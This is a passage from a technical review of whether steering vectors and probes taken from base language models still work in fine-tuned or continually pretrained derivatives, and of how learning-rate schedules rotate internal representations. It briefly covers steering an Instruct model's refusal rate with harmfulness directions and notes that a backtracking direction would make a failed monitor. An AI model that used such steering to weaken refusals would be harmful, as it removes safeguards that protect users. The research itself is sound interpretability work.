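| Recipient | No vectors | Base model's vectors | Instruct model's vectors | Math model's vectors |
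|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5 | 22.7 (1.00) | 9.0 (0.38) | 7.6 (0.32) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 13.4 | 23.2 (0.94) | 23.8 (1.00) | 16.6 (0.31) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.3 | 19.5 (0.36) | 16.1 (0.21) | 34.1 (1.00) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 36.4 (1.00) | 20.8 (0.36) | 30.0 (0.74) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.8 | 37.5 (0.55) | 38.9 (1.00) | 34.8 (−0.34) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 23.4 (0.32) | 15.8 (0.05) | 42.8 (1.00) |
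| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 9.2 (1.00) | 3.2 (0.28) | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3.3 | 17.0 (0.74) | 21.8 (1.00) | – |

The base models' vectors recovered 36% and 32% of the possible gain on the two Math models, compared with 94% and 55% on the Instruct models. They still raised both Math models' scores by 8 or 9 points, so they kept some of their effect after continued pretraining. Sinii and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and instruction tuning largely preserve the directions involved. That seems too strong for the Math models, where the vectors missed about two thirds of the possible gain.

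The Math models' vectors recovered 0.32 of the gain on the 1.5B base model and 0.74 on the 7B base model. On the 7B Instruct model, they lowered the score by one percentage point, from 35.8 to 34.8. The recovered fraction there is as large as −0.34 only because that model's own vectors add just three points.

A normalised gain shouldn't be read as the cosine of a rotation. If training had only rotated one effective direction, vectors would lose roughly the same share of their effect when moved from base to Math as from Math to base. The normalised gains for the two transfers are close at 1.5B (0.36 and 0.32) but far apart at 7B (0.32 and 0.74). Read as cosines, the 7B gains would give angles of 71° and 42° for the same rotation.

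### Continued pretraining compared with instruction tuning

It is tempting to infer from the table that continued pretraining damages steering vectors more than instruction tuning does. The inference depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Instead of dividing by what the recipient gains from its own vectors, one can divide by what the base model gained from the same vectors:

| Recipient | Points added by base model's vectors | Share of the recipient's own gain | Share of the base model's gain |
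|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 9.8 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 8.2 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.1 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

By the second measure, the Math model is far ahead at 7B and only slightly behind at 1.5B. Neither measure is fair. The first penalises the Math models because only their own vectors bring out much of their mathematical ability. The second penalises the 7B Instruct model because it already scores 35.8 without vectors, which leaves them little to add. On the MinervaMath benchmark, that model scores 35.5 with and without its own vectors, so calculating the normalised gain would require dividing by zero.

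If we take the reported spread between evaluation runs as the margin of error, the difference between 0.94 and 0.36 at 1.5B is far outside it, but the difference between 0.55 and 0.32 at 7B is barely larger than its margin. These spreads also leave out any variation from retraining the vectors with a different random seed.

The Instruct models' vectors recovered only 0.38 and 0.36 of the gain on the base models, less than expected if instruction tuning left steering directions intact. On the 7B base model, the Math vectors did twice as well. The Instruct vectors may do worse because Instruct models already set out their solutions in a suitable form, so their vectors don't encourage that form, which the base models lack.

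The prompt format alone can determine whether a transfer succeeds. For the Llama results in the table, Sinii and colleagues gave the base and Instruct models the same template, the fixed text that surrounds each question. They also tested the same Instruct model with a different template, the one they had used for it in their other experiments. With that template, the base model's vectors changed the Instruct model's score from 11.8 to 11.7, a normalised gain of about zero instead of 0.74. All the Qwen models appear to have shared one template, so the format probably doesn't explain the difference between Math and Instruct.

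### Ancestry and positional encoding

The comparison also assumes that Qwen2.5 is the parent of Qwen2.5-Math. As described earlier, the weights did start from Qwen2.5, although Yang and colleagues write that they developed Qwen2.5-Math "on top of" Qwen2-Math, which could suggest otherwise. The older generation contributed training data, including synthetic problems generated by Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct.

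It is less clear which version of Qwen2.5 the Qwen2.5-Math models started from. According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), most of the pretraining used a context of 4,096 tokens and a RoPE base of 10,000, and the Qwen team raised these to 32,768 and 1,000,000 in the final stage. The settings in Hugging Face's *Qwen2.5-Math-7B / config.json* are 4,096 positions and a base of 10,000, and those for the 1.5B model are the same. Hugging Face's settings for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct have the larger values.

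Either the mathematics training began from a checkpoint saved before the long-context stage, or the team reset the values afterwards. An earlier checkpoint seems more likely, because the Qwen2.5-Coder team also describes raising the RoPE base from 10,000 to 1,000,000, which the finished Qwen2.5 would not have needed. In that case, the released Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B both derive from an earlier checkpoint, rather than one from the other, and only Qwen2.5-7B went through the long-context stage.

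Vectors from the base model are therefore used with a different positional encoding in the Math model, but with the same one in the Instruct model. This could matter more for steering than for probing one short sentence, since the model writes long solutions while the vectors are applied. Over 1,000 tokens, a pair of entries in the middle of the range rotates by about 10 radians in the Math models and by 1 radian in the others. But vectors from the Math model still recovered 0.74 of the gain when applied to the 7B base model, so the mismatch alone doesn't stop vectors from working.

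The 1.5B result is good evidence that one set of base-model vectors did worse on one Math model than on its Instruct counterpart. A general claim about the two kinds of training would need recipient models with similar room for improvement and the same positional encoding, and more than one training run.

### One opening word

Some of the gain has little to do with mathematical concepts. Sinii and colleagues also trained single vectors, each at one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and examined the vector at the last layer. No later layer processes this vector, so it acts directly on the scores of the possible next tokens. The token it favoured most was "To", and almost all of the effect fell on the first word of the solution. When they removed the vector and simply added "To" to the end of every prompt, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of what the vector had achieved. (For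 Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the corresponding word was "Step".)

The base model's vectors raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 9.1 points, slightly less than the single word "To" does. On the transfer table's scale, "To" would have a normalised gain of about 0.37, compared with 0.32 for the vectors. Sinii and colleagues don't report whether those vectors also make "To" more likely in the Math model, so much of the transferred effect could come from a better first word.

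The way the model chooses tokens also affects its score. The transfer tests appear to have sampled each token at random according to its probability. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B instead always takes the most probable token, it scores 24.8% without any vectors, up from 14.3%. Adding "To" helps by a similar amount under both methods, which would bring the unsteered model to about 35%. Well over half of the gain from the model's own vectors can therefore be achieved without a vector, and some of the gain could come from the vectors merely making the model's choices less random.

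The vector at the second-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B also makes "To" more likely, along with words that describe a calculation in progress and symbols that begin code comments. Most of its effect passes through the feedforward block of the final layer, so it depends on weights that continued pretraining can change. A vector near the output and one in the middle of the network could therefore work quite differently on a derivative, and a combined transfer score for all 28 vectors wouldn't show this difference.

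The vectors also depend on one another. When Sinii and colleagues added an early vector to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and followed its effect, the shift it caused at later layers was nearly perpendicular to the vectors they had trained there. The layers seem to produce the same result in different ways. Because the vectors are trained jointly, the one at layer 15 has adapted to activations that the first fourteen have already changed. If a derivative responds differently to those fourteen, the vector at layer 15 is added to activations unlike those it was trained on, even if its own direction is still right. A single sentiment vector at one layer would be a simpler test, with fewer ways to fail.

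### A backtracking direction from the base model

A vector from a base model can work in a derivative even when it has no effect in the base model. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model abandons one approach and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They used Llama 3.1 8B and a version of it distilled from R1, one of the pairs on which harmfulness probes transferred.

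The distilled model wrote solutions to 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked where the solutions backtracked. Ward and colleagues then ran the same texts through both models and took the activations at layer 10, roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. Subtracting the overall average gave one vector per model. The cosine between the two vectors was about 0.74, or an angle of 42°.

The base model's vector produced about as much backtracking when added to the distilled model as the distilled model's own vector did. Neither vector produced any backtracking in the base model, so a test on the base model alone would have missed the effect. Ward and colleagues infer that the direction already represented something in the base model, perhaps a more abstract concept, and that the reasoning training connected it to a new behaviour.

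The result is encouraging for old steering vectors, since this one lost very little of its effect despite a rotation of 42°. The objection about opening words also applies less here. The base model's vector did not directly raise the scores of words like "wait", and it worked better than several controls, including the average activation and vectors for other parts of a solution. However, random noise also had some effect, and the test measured success only by counting the words "wait" and "hmm".

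The same direction worked for steering but made a poor probe. It was present almost everywhere in the text and did not reliably mark where the model backtracked, so a monitor built from it would have failed.

This result comes from a single pair of models, and distillation on worked solutions trains the behaviour that the vector controls. There is no obvious reason why medical or code pretraining would connect a truth direction to a new behaviour in this way. A closer parallel, which nobody seems to have tested, might be a base-model direction for "an error follows" that starts to affect output only after training on code with its bug fixes.

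### Harmfulness vectors from OLMo checkpoints

Olmo 3 7B comes with checkpoints from its whole training run, so experimenters can take a harmfulness direction from the middle of pretraining and add it to the finished Instruct model. An exploratory experiment did this with the difference between mean activations at layer 15 on harmful requests from one dataset and on ordinary instructions from another. Without steering, the Instruct model refused about 31% of a mixture of harmful and harmless questions.

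Directions from the earliest checkpoints made the output incoherent, and rescaling them did not give reliable control over refusals. With directions from around step 100,000 onwards, a small push towards harmfulness raised the refusal rate in a predictable way. Directions taken after chat training had much larger effects. Pushing away from harmfulness lowered the refusal rate only modestly for all the directions.

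A direction from step 100,000 predates at least 800,000 further steps of pretraining, two later stages with their own data, and the chat training. It still had some effect on the Instruct model, which suggests that a harmfulness vector can remain partly usable through extensive next-token training. But this was the original pretraining run on a broad corpus, without an abrupt move to code or medicine. The weaker effect of the earlier directions has at least two possible explanations. Later training may have rotated the direction, or the concept may not have been fully formed when the experimenters measured it. A vector from a finished base model such as Llama 2 would avoid the second problem.

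Wording may account for some of the effect. The two datasets differ in vocabulary and sentence form as well as in harmfulness, and even a nearly untrained network separated them with a high AUC. A vector computed from them may therefore contain some of the differences in wording.

Refusals are also a poor outcome measure for the derivatives that matter most here. The foundation version of Code Llama, for example, may hardly refuse anything, so testing a harmfulness vector on it would need another measure, such as an independent classifier's ratings of the model's output.

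### Steering inside code models

Models trained heavily on code can still respond to simple steering vectors. In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) tried to change which programming language or library a model chooses. They tested two code derivatives, CodeGemma-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and the general model Llama 3.1 8B.

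The steering vector for each pair of alternatives, such as Python and C++ or PyTorch and TensorFlow, was the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts that called for one and on prompts that called for the other. Half of the prompts were used to choose the best layer, and the rest were used for testing. Without steering, all three models strongly preferred common options such as Python and NumPy, even when the prompt mentioned neither alternative. The vectors shifted these choices substantially and sometimes overrode an explicit request for the other option. In CodeGemma, they often determined the choice almost completely. Rarer options, including the libraries Boost and CuPy, were harder to induce, and steering too strongly produced repetitive or unfinished code.

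Rahman and colleagues computed every vector in the model they steered, so their results don't show whether vectors computed in the base models would still work. Training on code would also be expected to sharpen the concepts they tested. The weaker effects in Llama 3.1 8B are consistent with this, but a comparison of three models from three families can't establish it.

The missing step would take little work. Researchers could apply the Python vector from Qwen2.5-7B unchanged to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and compare its effect with that of the existing vector. Testing a sentiment vector in the same experiment would show whether a concept that matters little in code transfers less well than one that matters a great deal.

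### How much steering varies within one model

Attributing a weak effect to continued pretraining requires knowing how uneven steering is in an unchanged model. Tan, Chanin and colleagues measured this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), using Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They used 40 datasets of two-choice questions, each about one trait, such as willingness to be corrected. They added the steering vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, recorded how far the score of the answer showing the trait exceeded that of the other answer, and fitted a line relating this difference to strength. The slope of the line is the steerability, which is positive if the vector works as intended and negative if it has the opposite effect.

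The slope varied widely between questions. In several datasets, the vector shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions. This was partly because some vectors worked better when the intended answer was option A and others when it was option B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the two options in the data they used to compute the vectors.

Changing the prompt also weakened vectors. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, then compared an old vector's slope with that of a vector computed under the new prompt, much as Sinii and colleagues compared a donor's vectors with a model's own. Old vectors usually carried over fairly well but not fully, and they did better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. If the same holds between models, a vector should transfer best to a derivative that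 ordinarily behaves much like the base model. BioMistral's sharp fall on PubMedQA would then suggest that the base model's vectors may steer it poorly, though this is conjecture.

Later work has made some of the variation more predictable. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applies a model's output matrix, which normally turns the last activation into token scores, to activations from earlier layers and counts how often the correct next word scores highest. Across 24 pairs of answer classes, the best layer's score on this measure predicted how strongly a difference of means could steer the output, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards a particular continent raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.77. For concepts related to whether a number is odd or even, the change was typically below 0.01.

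The choice of layer made a similar difference. In Gemma 2 2B, a small neural network could recover most of the answers from the middle layers, but adding a difference of means there had no effect on the output. Adding it a few layers before the end did change the output. But Billa also steered refusal from the middle layer of a small Llama chat model. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Sinii and colleagues found that single vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached about 21% accuracy, while those at layers 22 and 25 reached 36% and 38%. They traced the drop to a normalisation step at the start of layer 25.

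If continued pretraining changes the layer at which a concept begins to affect the output, an old vector may fail at its original layer but still work at a neighbouring one. Researchers testing a vector on Code Llama should therefore try several layers before concluding that it no longer works. Billa's measure needs no training and could show in advance whether the layer has changed, but only for concepts that a single next word can express, which is rarely the case for truth and harmfulness.

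Both studies also suggest that how well a concept steers depends more on the concept than on the model. Tan and colleagues found that similar datasets were steerable in both of their chat models. Billa's measure, computed on Gemma 2 2B, predicted the steering results in Llama 3.1 8B almost as well as the same measure computed on Llama itself. A concept that steers well in Llama 2 will therefore probably steer well in Code Llama with a newly computed vector, but these results don't show how much of that effect the original Llama 2 vector would keep.

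So much variation makes small tests unreliable. Suppose a vector moves 60% of inputs in the intended direction in the base model and 50% in the derivative. With a separate set of 100 inputs for each model, this difference is only 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could easily produce it. Testing both models on the same inputs, with the same answer order and prompt template, and comparing the effects input by input would remove much of the noise.

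## Training experiments on rewarmed learning rates

A finished derivative differs from its base model in the amount of training, the data and the learning rate, so comparing finished models can't show which of these moved a direction. Training experiments can vary the learning rate alone. In the experiments described here, higher learning rates worsened a model's fit to the old data more and rotated its internal representations further. None of the experiments tracked a sentiment, truth or harmfulness direction.

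### Warmup, peak and decay

Each training step changes the model's weights a little:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta_t\,u_t$$

Here $W_t$ stands for all the weights at step $t$, $u_t$ is an update computed from the gradient of the loss, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. Meta trained Llama 2 and Code Llama with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the gradient for each weight, so the learning rate largely determines how far the weights move at each step.

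The usual schedule has a linear warmup and a cosine decay. The rate climbs in a straight line to a peak $\eta_{\max}$ over the first $T_w$ steps, then falls along half a cosine wave to $\eta_{\min}$ at the last step $T$:

$$\eta_t = \begin{cases} \eta_{\max}\,\dfrac{t}{T_w} & t \le T_w \\[2ex] \eta_{\min} + \dfrac{\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min}}{2}\left(1+\cos\left(\pi\,\dfrac{t-T_w}{T-T_w}\right)\right) & t > T_w \end{cases}$$

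A base model finishes pretraining at a low learning rate, and keeping the rate that low can make the model slow to learn a new corpus. Developers therefore often rewarm the rate by running a similar schedule again from the base model's weights. The table shows this across three successive generations of models, as Touvron and colleagues, Rozière and colleagues, and Azerbayev and colleagues describe them.

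| Model | Starts from | Peak rate | Warmup steps | Final rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 13B | Random weights | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Llama 2 34B, 70B | Random weights | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Code Llama 7B, 13B | Llama 2 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Code Llama 34B, 70B | Llama 2 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Llemma 7B | Code Llama 7B | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 500 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ planned, about 7 × 10⁻⁶ reached |
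| Llemma 34B | Code Llama 34B | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 500 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

Code Llama 7B's learning rate rose again to a peak ten times Llama 2 7B's final rate. This peak is inferred from the statement that Code Llama 7B kept Llama 2's rate; the other sizes have explicit figures. Llemma 7B's peak was a third of Code Llama 7B's, and its training run failed before the learning rate had finished decaying.

Rozière and colleagues chose a high peak learning rate for Code Llama. They note that later training stages normally use lower rates than pretraining does, but say they kept Llama 2's original rate because it gave the best results. They don't specify which results, but these were presumably code benchmarks, so the rate they chose may not be the best one for preserving a truth direction.

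Code Llama 7B took about 125,000 steps in its main stage, at an average learning rate of 1.55 × 10⁻⁴. At Llama 2's final rate, the learning rates over the same number of steps would have added up to about a fifth as much. Llemma 7B saw a third as many tokens as Code Llama 7B, but its learning rates add up to only an eighth as much. This sum is a crude measure of how far the weights moved, because successive steps can cancel. If the steps point in unrelated directions, the distance grows with the square root of the sum of the squared learning rates, and Llemma's distance is about a fifth of Code Llama's. By either measure, the code stage probably accounts for more of the change between Llama 2 and Llemma 7B than the token counts suggest.

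### Higher peaks and the old data

Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023) compared three peak learning rates in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*. They started from Pythia 410M, which was pretrained on the Pile, a large public collection of mostly English text and code. They continued its training without replay on SlimPajama, a newer collection from similar sources. The learning rate rose to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, 3 × 10⁻⁴ (Pythia's original peak) or 6 × 10⁻⁴, then decayed to a tenth of its peak over 240 billion tokens.

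At the end of the decay, runs with higher peak learning rates had a lower loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, on SlimPajama and a higher loss on the Pile. All three runs used the same data and number of tokens, so the differences must come from the learning rate or from chance variation between runs.

The length of the warmup hardly mattered. Gupta and colleagues tried warmups lasting 0%, 0.5%, 1% and 2% of the new data, and after 50 billion tokens the runs had similar losses. Without any warmup the loss spiked at first, but the effect didn't last. The shorter warmups of Code Llama and Llemma therefore probably matter less than their peak learning rates.

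For a short run, rewarming may not help with the new data. A model that kept a constant learning rate learned SlimPajama better than the rewarmed models for the first 100 billion tokens, and fell behind only later. PMC-LLaMA and Meditron each trained on fewer tokens than that. Someone training a similar medical model might be able to keep the rate low, with little loss of medical learning and less disturbance to the model's old directions. But medical papers may differ more from a general corpus than SlimPajama does from the Pile, so this would need testing.

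The same group then tested how much of the damage comes from the change of data and how much from the higher learning rate. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues pretrained a 405M-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, then rewarmed the learning rate and continued training on either SlimPajama or the Pile itself. The table gives the largest rise in Pile loss above its value at the start of rewarming.

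| Peak rate | More of the Pile | SlimPajama |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Rewarming the learning rate worsened the model's predictions even on data it had already been training on. Doubling the peak added 0.10 with either corpus, and changing the corpus added 0.25 at either peak. The two effects seem additive in these four runs, though each combination was run only once. The 0.25 doesn't measure the effect of new data alone, because both SlimPajama runs also rewarmed the learning rate.

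Ibrahim and colleagues reset the optimiser's running averages before each stage, which could also raise the loss. However, the loss rose in the runs that rewarmed the learning rate but not in the one that kept it at 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the reset is unlikely to be the main cause.

Some of the damage may be temporary. The curves for unchanged data cover only the first 100 billion of 300 billion tokens, and the learning rate was still almost 80% of its peak where they end. During training on SlimPajama, the Pile loss rose by up to 0.35, then fell to 0.27 above its starting value. In Gupta and colleagues' runs on unchanged data, the model's scores on the two corpora worsened and then improved along the same line. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model climbs out of a loss minimum during warmup and returns towards it as the learning rate decays. If activations behaved in the same way, an old probe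 could do badly on a checkpoint from mid-training and well on the finished model.

### Replay and schedules without rewarming

To measure the effect of replay, Ibrahim and colleagues replaced part of the new data with text from the Pile and kept the total token count constant. They used 300 billion tokens for SlimPajama and 200 billion for German web text, which differs much more from the Pile. They rewarmed the learning rate to 3 × 10⁻⁴ in every run. The model's loss on the Pile was 2.17 at the start.

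| Share of Pile text | Pile loss after SlimPajama | SlimPajama loss | Pile loss after German | German loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | – | – | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |

Without replay, loss on the old data rose five times as much when the new data was German as when it was SlimPajama. With 1% replay, the rise shrank by about two thirds for SlimPajama and by half for German, while loss on the new data barely worsened. In a model with about 10 billion parameters, 5% replay reduced the rise with SlimPajama from 0.23 to 0.04.

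Shares of general text as small as those in the Code Llama and Llemma mixtures can thus greatly affect forgetting. Llemma's replay was less exact than in these experiments because it used the Pile in place of Llama 2's own data. It is also unclear whether code and mathematics are closer to the German case or the SlimPajama case.

Replay protects the model's predictions on old text, but this doesn't guarantee that its concept directions are preserved. Lee and Kondor proved that activations can change while the outputs stay the same.

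Another approach is to avoid rewarming altogether. Ibrahim and colleagues tested schedules in which the rate warms up once, falls to a constant level and stays there from one corpus to the next. When the developer wants a finished model, the rate falls quickly from the constant level $\eta_c$ to its minimum between steps $t_a$ and $t_e$:

$$\eta_t = \eta_c\left(\frac{\eta_{\min}}{\eta_c}\right)^{\frac{t-t_a}{t_e-t_a}}$$

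The next round of training starts from a checkpoint saved before step $t_a$, so the learning rate never has to rise again. A 405M-parameter model trained this way on three successive 100-billion-token portions of SlimPajama did about as well as one trained with repeated cosine schedules, and it forgot very little between portions. All three portions came from the same corpus, so the experiment doesn't show how well this schedule would work after a switch to code.

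According to Ibrahim and colleagues, DeepSeek started a code derivative from a checkpoint of DeepSeek-V2 whose learning rate had not yet decayed. It trained the derivative on 6 trillion tokens with 30% replay. If the public base model went through a final decay that this checkpoint did not, a probe test is harder to interpret, because a probe fitted on the public model would have to work despite both that decay and the code training. The same problem probably affects Qwen2.5-Math, which seems to have started from an unreleased earlier checkpoint.

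### The mean principal angle

The closest measurement of movement inside the model comes from supervised fine-tuning on instructions. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each: OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3. They used a range of learning rates and held each rate constant after a 20-step warmup. To compare a model with its starting point, they calculated the mean principal angle at a chosen layer:

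1. Collect the residual-stream activations of both models and subtract each model's average.
2. For each model, find the $k$ perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. These are the rows of the matrices $Q_{\text{base}}$ and $Q_{\text{FT}}$.
3. Multiply the matrices to get $Q_{\text{base}}Q_{\text{FT}}^{\top}$, and find its singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_k$. Each is the cosine of one principal angle between the two subspaces.
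4. Average the angles:

$$\text{MPA} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\arccos\sigma_i$$

The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The mean is zero if the two models' activations vary mainly within the same subspace, and 90° if the two subspaces are entirely perpendicular.

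In all four models, higher learning rates led to larger angles and more forgetting at the same training loss. Comparing runs at equal loss rules out the explanation that the high-rate models had merely learned more of the new task. Rofin and colleagues measured forgetting by the average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of general ability. They also tried CKA, but its changes during fine-tuning were too noisy to be useful.

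For Gemma 3, they checked the angle against sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of features. The total change in the features' strengths tracked the angle almost perfectly, which makes it less likely that the angle reflects only a change of coordinates that doesn't affect the model's features. But because this is a total, a few features could have moved much more or much less than the rest.

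In OLMo 1, most of the increase in the angle came in the first steps, and it grew slowly after that. The order of the runs by learning rate was visible almost from the start. To see why, Rofin and colleagues took the updates from the first 100 steps and measured the angle and the loss partway along each one. As the step got longer, the angle grew roughly in proportion to its length, while the loss fell by less and less.

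Suppose, for example, that a step of length $s$ lowers the loss by $2s - s^2$ and turns the subspace by $s$ degrees. A step of length 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.75 and turns the subspace by 0.5°, whereas a step of length 1 lowers the loss by 1 and turns the subspace by 1°. The longer step turns the subspace 50% more per unit of loss reduction. Over many steps, training at a higher learning rate therefore turns the subspace further before reaching the same loss, provided the turns accumulate instead of cancelling.

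If the early rise also occurs in continued pretraining, rotation will not grow in proportion to the number of tokens. A truth probe still worked after Chinese-LLaMA-2's 13 billion tokens of training. Code Llama was trained on 500 billion, but that gap would then be less worrying than the ratio suggests. However, the first steps of instruction tuning also introduce an unfamiliar chat format with new tokens, which may explain part of the early movement. Continued pretraining introduces no such format, but it runs far longer and often on more varied data.

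### Sharpness and the decayed base model

The same fine-tuning rate can do more harm to one checkpoint than to another. Rofin and colleagues explain this by sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most steeply curved direction (formally, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives). Along one direction with curvature $\lambda$, the loss near a minimum is $\lambda x^2/2$, and a step of plain gradient descent gives

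$$x \to (1 - \eta\lambda)\,x$$

The distance from the minimum shrinks only if the learning rate $\eta$ is below $2/\lambda$, so training cannot settle where the sharpness $\lambda$ is above $2/\eta$. As the learning rate decays, this limit rises and the model can move into sharper regions.

If $\lambda = 50{,}000$, each step at Llama 2 7B's final learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ multiplies $x$ by −0.5, so the model approaches the minimum. Each step at the peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ multiplies $x$ by −14, so the model leaves the region. These thresholds don't apply directly to Llama 2, because AdamW rescales each weight's gradient and training uses random batches. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive proof that large language models behave this way.

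The evidence comes from checkpoints saved during pretraining. Calculating true sharpness takes too much compute for a large model, so the researchers added tiny random changes to the weights and measured how much the predictions shifted. By this measure, sharpness rose during the pretraining of five models. Two of them, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, had a constant learning rate for most of pretraining. Their sharpness stayed flat during that period and increased rapidly once the rate began to fall.

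The researchers then fine-tuned a series of SmolLM3 checkpoints for 500 steps each. The mean principal angle between each checkpoint and its fine-tuned version stayed about the same until the learning rate began to decay, then rose sharply, as did forgetting. A base model released after this decay would therefore be in its most easily disturbed state when someone rewarms the learning rate. The rise in loss that Ibrahim and colleagues saw on unchanged data fits this account, although they didn't measure sharpness.

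One experiment by Rofin and colleagues goes against the idea that decaying the learning rate raises sharpness. They continued SmolLM3's pretraining from a late checkpoint for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with a decay to zero over the second half. Sharpness should have risen only in the run with the decay, but it followed a similar course in both and seemed to fall slightly. They suggest that the run was too short or that their substitute data disturbed it, and they make no causal claim. A change in the data mixture around the start of the original decay could also have contributed to the pattern in the checkpoints.

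An earlier checkpoint is not necessarily a better starting point. Gupta and colleagues continued pretraining from three Pythia checkpoints, and the two earlier ones ended with higher loss on both the Pile and SlimPajama. They did not measure angles between concept directions, so an old probe might still transfer better from an earlier checkpoint, but the resulting model would be worse at predicting text.

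### A small model trained on mathematics

In a small experiment reported in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B on Dolly, a collection of instructions and answers, for 300 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, then on GSM8K's mathematics problems for 600 steps at eight times that rate. Across three runs, the average loss on unseen GSM8K problems fell from 1.40 to 1.10, while the loss on unseen Dolly text rose from 2.58 to 2.98.

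Wang chose the learning rate by trying several on the same data with one random seed. The table compares the final loss on Dolly with that of a model that continued training on Dolly at the normal rate.

| Rate on GSM8K, relative to normal | Extra loss on Dolly |
|---|---|
| 1× | 0.05 |
| 2× | 0.06 |
| 4× | 0.11 |
| 8× | 0.44 |

Raising the learning rate from 1× to 2× normal barely changed the extra loss, but going from 4× to 8× quadrupled it. Wang chose the highest rate because the damage there passed a preset threshold, so the effect at 8× is a poor estimate of the effect in a typical run. The extra loss at 8× was nearly the same with two other seeds, at 0.45 and 0.43. The small extra loss at the normal rate suggests that the mathematics data alone did limited harm.

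These rates aren't comparable with Llemma's because each of Wang's steps used about 2,000 tokens, compared with Llemma's 4 million, and Wang's whole mathematics stage used little over a million. The general pattern may still carry over, with damage staying small up to some rate and then growing quickly. The peak learning rates in the Pythia experiments produced a more gradual trade-off.

Wang also estimated how many directions the activations effectively use. In the mathematics runs, this number rose from about 814 to 817 out of 1,024, a tiny change compared with the rise in Dolly loss. Rotating the whole space would not change the estimate, so it can't show whether a concept direction moved.

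### From a subspace to one concept

The pretraining experiments measured the effect of the learning rate on the old data's loss, and Rofin and colleagues measured its effect on the subspace angle. Even if a higher rate causes more forgetting, and forgetting comes with a larger angle, it is an inference that the truth direction also rotates more, because a larger subspace angle does not geometrically guarantee a greater rotation of that direction.

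In the earlier two-dimensional CKA example, a 90° rotation reduced the old probe's accuracy to chance, but the mean principal angle with $k = 2$ is zero because the activations fill the same plane before and after. With $k = 10$, if nine principal angles are zero and the tenth is 90°, the mean is only 9°. The old probe would fail for a concept along the direction that turned, while concepts along the other nine would be unaffected.

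A concept can also lie mostly outside the top $k$ directions, which are those along which activations vary most from text to text. In Llama 2, these directions may include the two coordinates with massive activations and may capture little about truth.

Still, higher learning rates probably rotate concept directions further on average. Much of the rotation in Tsatsos's distilled models seemed to be general, and if rewarming causes a similar rotation, a harmfulness direction would probably rotate too. A probe's performance might drop only slightly, though, because rotations of 17° to 35° hardly reduced the AUC in Tsatsos's tests.

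The fine-tuning result may also only partly apply to continued pretraining. Rofin and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, whereas Code Llama's rate fell to a thirtieth of its peak, and some of the movement might reverse during such a decay. Replay could also limit the rotation, or it could preserve the loss on the original data while the directions keep rotating. Neither the loss nor the mean principal angle is enough to determine which happens for a particular concept.

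Ibrahim and colleagues released checkpoints from most of their continued-pretraining runs, which makes a more direct test fairly cheap. A researcher could transfer a sentiment probe from the model pretrained on the Pile to the later checkpoints, with each checkpoint's own probe as the reference. If the relevant checkpoints are among those released, the existing runs already separate most of the possible causes:

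| Comparison | Kept the same | Effect tested |
|---|---|---|
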